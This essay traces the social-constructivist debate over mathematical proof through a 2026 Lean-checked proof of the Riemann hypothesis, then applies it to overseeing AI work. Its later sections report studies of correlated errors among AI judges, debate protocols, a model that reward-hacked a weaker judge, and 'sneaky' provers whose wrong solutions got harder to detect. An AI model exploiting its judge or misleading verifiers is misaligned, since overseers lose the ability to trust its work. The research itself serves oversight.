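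Running a checker is more like using a calculator than relying on testimony, because the result doesn't depend on anybody's honesty. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that the person who runs it learns nothing they could explain at a blackboard. Reading the 17 million lines at a minute per line would take one person about 157 years of full-time work, most of it spent on routine steps.

Hales (2026) wrote in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what mattered to him about mathematics was its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". A checked proof offers that kind of reliability even if nobody has understood it.

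A week before Alpöge's release, Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, raised a related concern about OpenAI's October papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes theorems verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Following Descartes, he doesn't consider a result something he knows until he has studied it and convinced himself.

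The best part of Friedman's argument is that doubting a claim helps the doubter understand it. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Trying and failing to picture a line that meets the circle three times convinces you of this and sharpens your picture of circles. Friedman's teachers challenged his arguments even when they probably didn't doubt the results. Lean rejects bad steps as a sceptic would, but a person who leaves this work to a program misses the benefit of doing it.

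Friedman's standard for knowledge is too strict to describe how mathematicians work, since almost none have studied the proofs of all the theorems they cite. If relying on Lean is an appeal to authority, so is citing Wiles on Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's advantage is that anyone can repeat its checks, though most people who believe the Riemann proof haven't, and rely on Sutherland, Rubinstein and the others. Friedman's argument is stronger as advice about training, because a student who only ever sees a checker accept or reject proofs will not learn to find the weak points in an argument.

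### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge expected others to simplify the proof greatly, and the process Tao had called digestion began at once. By 21 November Rubinstein had written a 164-page guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It explains the argument for the zeta function alone, in the style of classical number theory. A day later he had a second version of 265 pages.

Rubinstein's guide starts from an inequality, (M), which gives an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. Alpöge's note describes a sum of this kind, which shows how such a bound can lead to the hypothesis. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Add up Λ(n)(X/n − 1) for all n up to X, and compare the result with

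X log X − (1 + γ)X,

where γ is about 0.577. For X = 10, the sum is 9.11 and the estimate is 7.25, so the difference is 1.86. Each zero of the zeta function with real part β adds a wave to this difference, and the height of the wave grows like X to the power β. If any zero had a real part above 1/2, the difference would keep swinging up and down by more than √X allows. An upper bound of roughly √X rules out the upward swings, and therefore the zero.

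The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from (M) and two estimates that Rubinstein's draft proves from published theorems. It reduces (M) to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright. It also lists what it takes from the Lean code and what remains to be written. It works through the simplest case in full, using a figure-of-eight curve called the lemniscate. A number theorist can learn from the guide how the proof is organised, but would still have to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

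Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that an accompanying prose proof is correct, because the two may argue differently. They found such mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. With the Riemann hypothesis, people are translating in the other direction, from code to prose, but mismatches are still possible. Lean guarantees the final theorem, but not that thirteen hypotheses in Rubinstein's prose express what the code proves. Someone will have to compare them with the code or prove them separately.

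On 24 November Buzzard said, in a remark quoted by McBurnett, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The next day Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition is about as long as the longest formal proof that Asperti and colleagues listed in 2009, though it can build on a much larger library.

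Rubinstein checked the compact edition by 26 November. The theorem statements were identical to the originals, and six kernels accepted the proof after a five-hour run. Because the first certification had settled what to compare and which checkers to use, he could repeat the procedure without another argument about standards. At a minute per line, one person could read the entire readable edition in under three years, and a few specialists could divide it and finish in months. By then, Alpöge had said he suspected most of his original code was unnecessary.

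Someone who has read the shorter code is still a long way from having a proof that a lecturer could present. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the result still lacked a definitive exposition and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Three days later, Landymore reported that Alpöge had not released a paper explaining the code, though he promises one in his note. The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

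## Does consensus make a proof or only recognise one?

The general acceptance that the Clay institute requires could be a sign that a proof was correct all along, or it could be part of what makes it a proof. People who call proof a social process may be making any of three claims:

- The claim about knowledge is that people come to know that a proof is correct through a community's acceptance of it.
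- The claim about standards is that what counts as a proof depends on what a community requires of one.
- The claim about truth is that agreement makes mathematical statements true.

The claim that mathematicians learn through consensus whether a proof is correct is easy to confuse with the claim that consensus makes it correct. Most people learn from the news who won an election, but the news doesn't decide the result. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis mainly made the first claim, about knowledge, in 1979. Lamport's remark about a general election answers only the second, about truth.

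### Tymoczko, Hersh, Ernest and Bloor

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that if mathematicians accepted the four-colour theorem as a theorem, they would be changing what they meant by "proof". The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove it. Tymoczko thought a proof had to be convincing, formalizable and surveyable, meaning that people can go through it and check it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the proof, and he compared that part to an experiment that filled a gap in an otherwise traditional proof. Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied that surveyability depends on the reader. Students can't follow many of the proofs that professionals accept, and nobody rejects the proofs for that reason.

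The mathematician Reuben Hersh called his view humanism. He thought mathematics was social, like money or war, rather than physical or mental. In a review of Hersh's book and one by Paul Ernest, the mathematician Gold (1999) explains that for Hersh, people create mathematical objects but then lose control of them. For example, mathematicians introduced the function x², but they then discovered that it is even (x and −x give the same value) and can't now decide that it is odd.

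Ernest, a philosopher of mathematics education, seemed to go further. In *Texts and the Objects of Mathematics* (1997), he described mathematical objects as products of mathematical discourse. He admitted that he had to explain how something "so apparently flimsy as a shared fiction" could become so solid. Gold took him to mean that x² could become odd at any time if the community changed its rules.

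The sociologist David Bloor is the hardest of the four to place. He led the "strong programme" in the sociology of knowledge, which tries to explain true beliefs by the same kinds of social causes as false ones. This is a rule for doing sociology, and someone could follow it while thinking that arithmetic is true whatever people believe. But Bloor also followed Ludwig Wittgenstein in treating mathematical rules as social institutions. *Questions for a Social Practice Philosophy of Mathematics Based on Later Wittgenstein* (Ernest, 2026) quotes a passage in which Bloor bases knowledge on "the consensus of action rather than the consensus of opinion or belief". People who all count in the same way agree in action, even if they have never discussed how to count. Ernest compares this agreement to the close fit between an engine's pistons and cylinders, rather than to the terms of a contract. Lamport's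 joke does not apply to this view, because the view does not hold that people vote on theorems.

### Dinosaurs and a very large prime

The mathematics writer Martin Gardner attacked Hersh's views twice. In 1981, reviewing a book by Hersh and Philip Davis in The New York Review of Books, he argued that when two dinosaurs met two others, there were four dinosaurs, though nobody was there to count them. In 1997 he reviewed Hersh's *What Is Mathematics, Really?* The logician Davis (1997) forwarded that review to a mailing list, with Hersh's replies inserted between the paragraphs, in *I thought this exchange would interest this list*.

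Hersh answered the dinosaur objection by distinguishing numbers used as adjectives from numbers used as nouns. The word "four" describes a group of animals in "four dinosaurs" but names an abstract object in "four is even". Hersh could therefore accept that there were four dinosaurs and still deny that the number four existed before people did.

Gardner's other example is harder to handle this way. In 1996 a computer search found that 2¹³⁹⁸²⁶⁹ − 1, a number with 420,921 digits, is prime. Gardner thought it had been prime before there were any people. The number can't be an adjective for any group of physical things, because the observable universe contains far too few atoms. Hersh had to say that people settled the matter without knowing it when they created the whole numbers. He accepted something close to this, replying "Yes, precisely!" when Gardner summarised him as believing that a system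 people invent can imply theorems nobody has found yet, but that these theorems exist only in mathematicians' collective minds.

In that reply, Hersh conceded that the number was already prime before 1996, when nobody knew it was and no community had agreed on it. He was therefore defending a view about where mathematical objects come from, not claiming that agreement makes each theorem true. Gardner was also less absolute than he sounded, and wrote in 1981 that the choice between realist and cultural ways of talking was mostly one of convenience. Hersh thought this missed the point, because he was asking what mathematical objects really are. A mathematician would test a number for primality in the same way whichever of them was right.

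Gardner and Hersh also argued about the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Gardner said that it follows with certainty in formal Euclidean geometry. Hersh replied that Spinoza, who used it as his example of something indubitable, lived long before anyone had a formal system for geometry. Spinoza was certain partly because he believed Euclid's parallel postulate. Hersh was right about this, and it supports the claim about standards. The step from the postulate to the theorem is still valid, but Spinoza's contemporaries took Euclid's argument as a proof about space itself, while mathematicians now take it as a proof about one geometry among several.

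### Cole's version

Philosophers mostly ignored these arguments until Julian Cole took them up. In *Mathematical Domains*, he tried to give social constructivism a firmer basis. The editors of the book in which it appeared, including Gold, thought social constructivism had probably gained more support among mathematicians than any other philosophy of mathematics in the previous 25 years. Like Hersh, Cole compared mathematical objects with institutions, but in *Humanism about abstract objects* he recalls being unsure whether he and Hersh agreed.

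Institutions begin at some point in time, but numbers don't seem to. There were no dollars in the year 1000, but hardly anybody would say there were no prime numbers before people thought of them. Dieterle (2010), in *Social construction in the philosophy of mathematics*, granted that Cole's theory had some initial appeal but objected that it couldn't explain this difference. Cole then revised the theory so that people can create objects that exist outside time. Oddly, this means that some statements about which mathematical objects exist used to be false but have now always been true. Retroactive laws work a little like this, since a parliament can decide this year what was legal last year, although it can also repeal such a law, while mathematicians can't repeal the prime numbers. Rytilä (2021), in *Social constructivism in mathematics?*, is sympathetic to social constructivism but concludes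 that Cole still hasn't adequately explained why mathematics is objective.

### Accepted proofs that were wrong

The four-colour theorem also provides the best-known example of a community accepting a false proof. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister, proposed to remove a region with at most five neighbours, colour the rest of the map, and then swap colours elsewhere to free one for the missing region. When the region had five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps, and the first could spoil the second. People accepted his proof for over a decade, according to Quanta Magazine (2023). In 1890 Percy Heawood produced a map on which the method fails.

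Mathematicians concluded that Kempe never had a proof. If acceptance made an argument a proof, they should have said that his was a proof for eleven years and then stopped being one. Realists, who think mathematical facts don't depend on people, point out that calling Kempe's argument an error assumes a standard beyond what his readers accepted.

A constructivist can reply that the standard may still be a human one. A football referee who misses an offside is wrong according to rules that people invented. Kempe's readers already required every step of a proof to work for every map, and they could see that his proof fell short once Heawood showed them a map for which a step failed. This reply defends the claim that the standard is human, but not the cruder idea that a proof is whatever a community currently accepts.

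Kempe's case is more awkward for anyone who thinks agreement also settles how a rule applies in each instance. Ernest quotes Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, on which communal agreement sustains rule-following. In 1885 nearly everyone who had considered the matter agreed that Kempe's proof followed the rules. If that agreement settled the question, there was no mistake for Heawood to find. A defender of this view could appeal instead to the agreement people would reach after enough criticism, but would then have to explain why criticism led them to reject the proof. The obvious explanation is Heawood's map.

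Gold's main objection was that constructivists confuse the facts of mathematics with people's knowledge of them. One of her examples amounts to arithmetic on a clock with six hours, numbered 0 to 5, where 3 + 4 = 1. A subgroup is a set of hours, such as 0, 2 and 4, in which adding members always gives another member. No subgroup has exactly five members, because a set that leaves out only one hour must contain 1 or 5, and adding either to itself repeatedly reaches all six hours. Gold complained that on Ernest's view mathematicians could make a set of five hours with this property exist. They could start using the word "subgroup" for something else, but they couldn't create such a set.

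Ernest largely concedes this point in his 2026 paper. He now accepts that applying explicit rules to strings of symbols leads to a result that is certain, a position he calls unusual for a constructivist of his kind. This leaves the community to choose the axioms, the methods of proof and the translation of ordinary mathematics into symbols. Going round a six-hour clock is a calculation by explicit rules, so he should agree with Gold about it. He had also argued that nobody could reduce all proofs to basic steps, even in principle, and Gold criticised him for basing this on a misstated theorem of logic. Ernest now thinks such a reduction is "not implausible".

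It is less clear how this fits with the rest of Ernest's philosophy. He still holds that a rule may not determine its own outcome, and he avoids the difficulty for symbols by saying that a rule either has been applied correctly or hasn't been applied at all. That is true by definition, but it means that something other than agreement determines whether a person or a computer has applied the rule, as realists had been saying.

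### How much mathematicians agree

Realists also cite the agreement among mathematicians as evidence. Gold says that any two mathematicians who understand the definitions should reach the same conclusions, whatever their cultures, and that this isn't true of economists or politicians. Gardner asked why, if people create theorems, no culture has ever decided that the cube of a right triangle's longest side equals the sum of the cubes of the other two.

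Constructivists can answer that mathematicians agree because they were trained the same way. Ernest adds that formal theories of number have to respect the way people already count, so that one and two make three. This account explains why students agree with their teachers, but not why people who had never met learned to count in compatible ways. Some of the agreement may also be superficial. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* points out that students often don't argue very hard with senior academics.

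Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most didn't change their minds.

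This last result is the most informative. The mathematicians who didn't change their minds after learning of the gap seem to have thought it didn't matter, rather than simply overlooked it, which suggests that they had different standards from their colleagues. But the experiment used only one argument, so it can't show how often mathematicians disagree like this. Judging a short argument in an experiment also differs a lot from refereeing, where an author can respond to an objection by adding the missing step. People can also disagree about whether an argument is complete without disagreeing about whether its conclusion is true.

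Other studies suggest that the disagreement is mostly about unusual or borderline cases. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who largely agreed about the typical proofs but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. The mathematicians also knew that many colleagues might not share their judgement of those two. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which every mathematician rejected the arguments with clear mistakes, while undergraduates spotted the mistakes only about half the time. The two groups' verdicts did not differ significantly on arguments whose validity was debatable.

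*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports that nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they believed a student or a mathematician had written them. This may be fairer than it sounds, because a teacher wants a student to show that they can do a routine step, while a colleague can take it for granted. But it still means that whether an argument passes as a proof depends partly on who wrote it and for whom.

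Weber (2015) suggests in *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice* that "proof" is a word like "mother". A typical mother gave birth to a child and also raises it, and people argue about the word only when different women do these things. A typical proof is convincing, deductive, possible for a person to follow and approved by other mathematicians. One of Weber's atypical examples is a published proof of a formula for π that consists of a few Mathematica commands. He also asked 108 mathematicians to imagine a respected colleague telling them that Smith had proved a conjecture. On average, they gave an 81 percent chance that reading the proof would make them certain of the result, and a 73 percent chance that a respected outlet would publish the proof.

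Gardner quotes Hersh as saying that proofs are "no more objective than aesthetic judgments in art and music". In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014), Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians, 47 of them doctoral students, to rate a proof that a book of especially elegant proofs calls "simply the best". It shows that if finitely many points don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The ratings fell into three groups. Fifty-one people found the proof beautiful, precise and useful, 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and 36 rated it low on everything. Weber and Czocher found much more agreement about whether typical proofs are valid, so Hersh's comparison seems wrong as a description of how mathematicians judge proofs.

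Inglis and Aberdein note that a consensus can be spurious if everyone makes the same mistake, as Kempe's readers did. Realists who argue from both agreement and past errors therefore have to explain why agreement is usually a good sign of correctness even though it sometimes fails. The most plausible explanation is that most mistakes in proofs are easy to see once someone points them out.

### What mechanical checking changes

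The historical cases support the claim about knowledge, at least for the period before mechanical checking. Hardly anyone then had a better way to find out whether a long proof was correct than to see whether the community accepted it, though this test was never perfectly reliable.

Mechanical checking also challenges this claim more than any other. Mathematicians knew the Riemann hypothesis was true within a day of the proof's release, before anybody had read most of it. They still relied on other people to write the checkers and to judge whether the formal statement was the right one, but they did not need a community to read, criticise and reuse the argument first.

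Tymoczko imagined a supercomputer reporting that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent, with a proof too long for anyone to understand, and asked whether people would believe it. People faced a similar choice when Lean's kernel accepted a proof of "False" in July 2026, and nobody gave up arithmetic. They trusted the kernel less than mathematics that had worked for centuries, so they looked for a bug. Gopinathan's version of the proof, which was short enough for people to survey, led them to it.

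The claim about standards also has good support. Cauchy's theorem on continuous functions needed an extra condition once mathematicians had settled on a stricter reading, and the calculus experiment suggests that standards still differ. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, the doctoral student Nesterov (2026) recalls that about a hundred years ago mathematicians adopted David Hilbert's definition, under which only a formal proof is a proof. This let them boast that their subject, unlike the natural sciences, didn't depend on consensus. Nesterov calls this "a convenient lie" because he knows of nobody who ever submitted an article with formal proofs.

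People now use proof assistants to write proofs that a computer can check step by step, so they no longer have to argue about whether a step follows. They still have to choose the rules. One of Lean's three standard axioms is a form of the axiom of choice, which mathematicians once disputed, and a community had to decide which checkers to run on the Riemann proof. De Toffoli and Duede's complaint that the proof is unintelligible is also about standards, and checking the proof with a kernel can't resolve it.

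None of the cases supports the claim about truth. Ellingsrud and Strømme settled their disagreement with the physicists by correcting a program rather than by negotiating a compromise between the two numbers. If the Riemann hypothesis is false, a long enough calculation could show it, however many mathematicians agree that it is true.

The claim that consensus makes a proof is most plausible for statements that the usual axioms can't settle. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, the hypothesis that no infinite size lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. Gödel showed that the usual axioms can't disprove it, and Cohen showed that they can't prove it. If mathematicians one day adopted a new axiom that settled it, realists would say the mathematicians had discovered the answer, while constructivists would say they had chosen it. A proof assistant couldn't resolve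 this disagreement, because it would check proofs from that axiom or a rival one equally well.

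## Consensus as a model for overseeing AI work

Agreement among mathematicians has usually been a good sign that a proof is correct, but it was reliable only under certain conditions, and AI changes most of them. This matters if we judge AI work by asking several reviewers and accepting whatever they agree on, a method that is especially appealing when nobody could check the work alone.

### Five conditions

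Readers must make different mistakes. The count of 317,206,375 twisted cubics was convincing because two unrelated methods produced it, whereas Kempe's readers overlooked the same gap for eleven years. Authors need a reputation to lose, so that they check their work before announcing it. Other people must reuse the result, because a false theorem may then contradict something they already know. Critics must be able to raise objections that others can check, as Immerman did with Deolalikar's proof. Readers must also be able to keep up with new claims, which they could not do when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once.

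| Condition | AI writes, people review | AI also reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Readers make different mistakes | Mostly holds, unless the readers all consult the same AI models | Mostly fails, even for models from different companies |
| Authors have a reputation to lose | Holds for the person or company releasing the work, but not for the model | Developers can reward or penalise a reviewer in training, which is a weaker substitute |
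| Reuse exposes mistakes | Holds for theorems and shared software, but hardly for a report that one client reads once | AI can reuse results quickly, but may build a lot on a mistake before anyone notices |
| Critics can object openly | Holds if the work is public and somebody can answer for it | AI can raise many objections, but somebody has to judge them and act on them |
| Readers can keep up | Fails in specialised fields | Holds |

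AI reviewers clearly improve only the last of these. A company can get more reviews by running more models, but it may get the same review many times.

Reputation still matters when AI writes a proof, because the company that announces it can be embarrassed, as OpenAI was over the Erdős problems in 2025. DeMillo and Lipton mention reports that AI companies now ask expert referees to screen some manuscripts before release. They call this a flagrant violation of the norms of peer review, because the companies choose the referees, who know where the work came from. That criticism is too harsh, because any screening is better than none. But approval from a referee chosen by the author is weaker evidence than approval from one chosen by an editor, and readers should know who chose the referee.

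DeMillo and Lipton also worry that reuse could spread mistakes instead of exposing them. If a false lemma entered a shared Lean library, people could use it to prove anything, and every later result that relied on it would be suspect. This is possible, but a contradiction in a library is also easy to notice. The kernel bug of July 2026 was discovered because somebody used it to "disprove" a famous conjecture. Reuse is a much weaker safeguard for most other AI work, because nobody will derive a contradiction from, for example, an AI model's mistaken summary of a contract.

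### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose a reviewer misses 30 percent of errors. If five such reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five miss a particular error is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. A sixth reviewer would reduce it to 0.07 percent.

Now suppose that 10 percent of errors are invisible to all of them, while each reviewer still misses 30 percent overall. Out of every 100 errors, a reviewer then misses the 10 invisible ones and 20 of the other 90, which is two in nine. The share that all five miss is

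0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)⁵ ≈ 0.1005,

or just over 10 percent. That is about 40 times as many as before, and a hundred more reviewers would only bring it down to 10 percent.

The shared blind spot can be detected only by comparing which errors the reviewers miss, because each reviewer misses 30 percent of errors with or without it. If the reviewers were independent, 9 percent of errors would get past both of them. If they shared the blind spot, 14.4 percent would, and the correlation between their misses would be 0.26, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always miss the same errors.

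The calculation assumes that one reviewer's objection is enough to stop a piece of work, which is roughly how mathematicians treat proofs. A panel that takes a majority vote does worse, because at least three of the five reviewers have to notice the error. It would miss 16.3 percent of errors if the reviewers were independent, and 16.9 percent with the shared blind spot. A lone reviewer who spots a mistake is therefore very valuable, but only if the others check the objection instead of outvoting it.

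### How similar AI models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

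Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after accounting for their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions, so high agreement alone is weak evidence of similarity. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its maximum possible value. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes by this measure.

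Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to mark written answers from 39 models, without giving the judges an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, which suggests that such reviewers tend to approve mistakes they would have made themselves. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers and only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

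Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel loses as a result. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2,

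where k is the number of judges and r is the correlation. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/r, or about 2.6 votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

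Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth four to six independent votes on the same kind of task. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI panel because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake most people share counted as correct. But the AI panel was also worth only two votes on a test with fixed answers.

Stronger models still tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

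A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, because the two kinds of model made different mistakes. Its majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the majority of the three strong models. On a second, harder set of examples, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 percent against 68.0. Adding models that make different mistakes can therefore improve a panel, but not if they are too inaccurate.

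Adding a different model as a reviewer can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that an AI model had written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of them, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was different.

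### Debates between AI models

Polling models leaves each one to find errors alone. In a debate, two AI models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides who is right. "AI Safety via Debate" proposed this method in 2018, in the hope that defending a lie would be harder than refuting one. Debate provides the open criticism that mathematicians rely on, and it should also help with blind spots, since a judge may recognise an error once a debater points it out.

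Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and chose scientific and technological topics that few of them would know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants in each group started with a false general belief about their topic. Those who judged alone chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the claims, which was false half the time, and accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Debate clearly helped, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

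Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several people's judgments. Taking a majority vote after the debates raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before groups talked for a few minutes about a debate they had read and 62.2 percent afterward. Mathematicians gain much more from talking to each other, probably because they bring different expertise, whereas these participants had all read the same transcript and knew little else about the subject.

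Requiring AI judges to agree could make them less accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Most of the drop came from panels where the majority had started with the correct belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 percent. Expanding panels from three judges to seven didn't significantly help, but using different models did. Deliberation raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. These results need some caution because the researchers had instructed the models to hold true or false beliefs, so the experiment partly measured how firmly a model sticks to a role.

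*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when criticism helps an AI judge. One model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, and another criticised the solution. The criticism helped the judge in three of the five combinations of models tested, mainly by stopping it from approving wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

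Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but this one fits the mathematical cases. For instance, Immerman knew more about the logic than most of Deolalikar's readers, and those readers could check Immerman's objections.

Developers also want to use judges' verdicts to train models, which gives the models an incentive to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, it approved more and more of them while their accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about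 45 percent of the gap between the last two.

This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the criticism. In early trials the critic learned to write very long arguments and won almost every time, because the judge favoured them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a good explanation. The early problem resembles the flood of manuscripts on a small scale, as the judge could not cope with everything the critic produced.

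It also shows why training is a poor substitute for reputation. A mathematician who persuades a referee to accept a false proof can still be embarrassed years later, when somebody finds the mistake. In this training, the reward depended only on the judge's immediate verdict, so the model received no penalty for a misleading criticism that convinced the judge.

### Solutions that people can follow

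An earlier OpenAI project tried to make AI work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems and a much smaller one to judge its solutions. They rewarded the large model for convincing the small one, with correct solutions when they asked it to be helpful and with wrong ones when they asked it to be "sneaky". They then trained the small model on these solutions and repeated the process, so that a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

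OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training the large model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes checking them as checking less optimised solutions. The prover-verifier game kept the solutions easy to check but achieved only half the improvement in accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. They were surprised that what helped the small model also helped people, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to use small models in place of human readers. But the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to detect, and the training required problems with known answers.

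A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), uses one model to find the solution and another to translate it into a form that a verifier can check, so the solver doesn't have to become less accurate. The paper does not measure how much this helps people. Rubinstein's guide to the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a similar division of work. In both cases, somebody has to check that the explanation matches the original.

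### Machines for the steps, people for the statement

The cases in mathematics suggest a division of labour in which machines check the steps of a proof, while people decide whether it proves the right statement and whether the result matters. Blind spots shared by AI reviewers are then much less dangerous in the part that machines check, because a kernel accepts a step only if it follows the rules, however plausible it looks. The community's certification of the Riemann proof came close to the ideal, since other people had written the formal statement long before the proof existed.

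People still have to do the rest of the work. Kallel and El Louadi point out that readers who used to check a proof line by line would also notice, in passing, if the statement made no sense. When a machine checks the lines, nobody does this unless it is their job. Kallel and El Louadi therefore want every formal result to have a named reviewer for its statement. The reviewer would know both the subject and the formal language, and would get credit or pay for the work. Journals would record the reviewer's name.

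Kallel and El Louadi also propose four levels of assurance:

1. A kernel has checked the proof.
2. The authors have also separated the statement from the proof, so that others can examine it.
3. A named expert has examined the statement.
4. Somebody has also published an argument that the statement means what people intended.

They place OpenAI's August 2026 results at the second level and the May disproof of Erdős's conjecture, in effect, at the fourth. Such labels would help outsiders more than the phrase "verified in Lean", which could describe any of the four levels. These labels record what someone has done, whereas Jaffe and Quinn's depended on authors knowing that their work was incomplete.

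AI can also help with the statement. It can look for cases that a definition wrongly excludes, or try to derive an absurd consequence from it, as Lakatos's pupils did with polyhedra. A program that tried a few small numbers would refute Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's theorem. These tests can expose a bad specification, but people still have to decide whether one that passes is what they wanted.

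### Work without a specification

Most AI work has no formal specification to check it against. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a piece of legal advice sound or a research project worthwhile. Even in areas with explicit rules, such as tax or accounting, a formal check usually covers only part of the question. Kallel and El Louadi accept this limit and warn that, in regulated decisions, people must never report a passed mechanical check as though it had settled a question of meaning.

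Consensus among AI models is especially tempting for such work because no better check is available. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates the risk using questions with known answers. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

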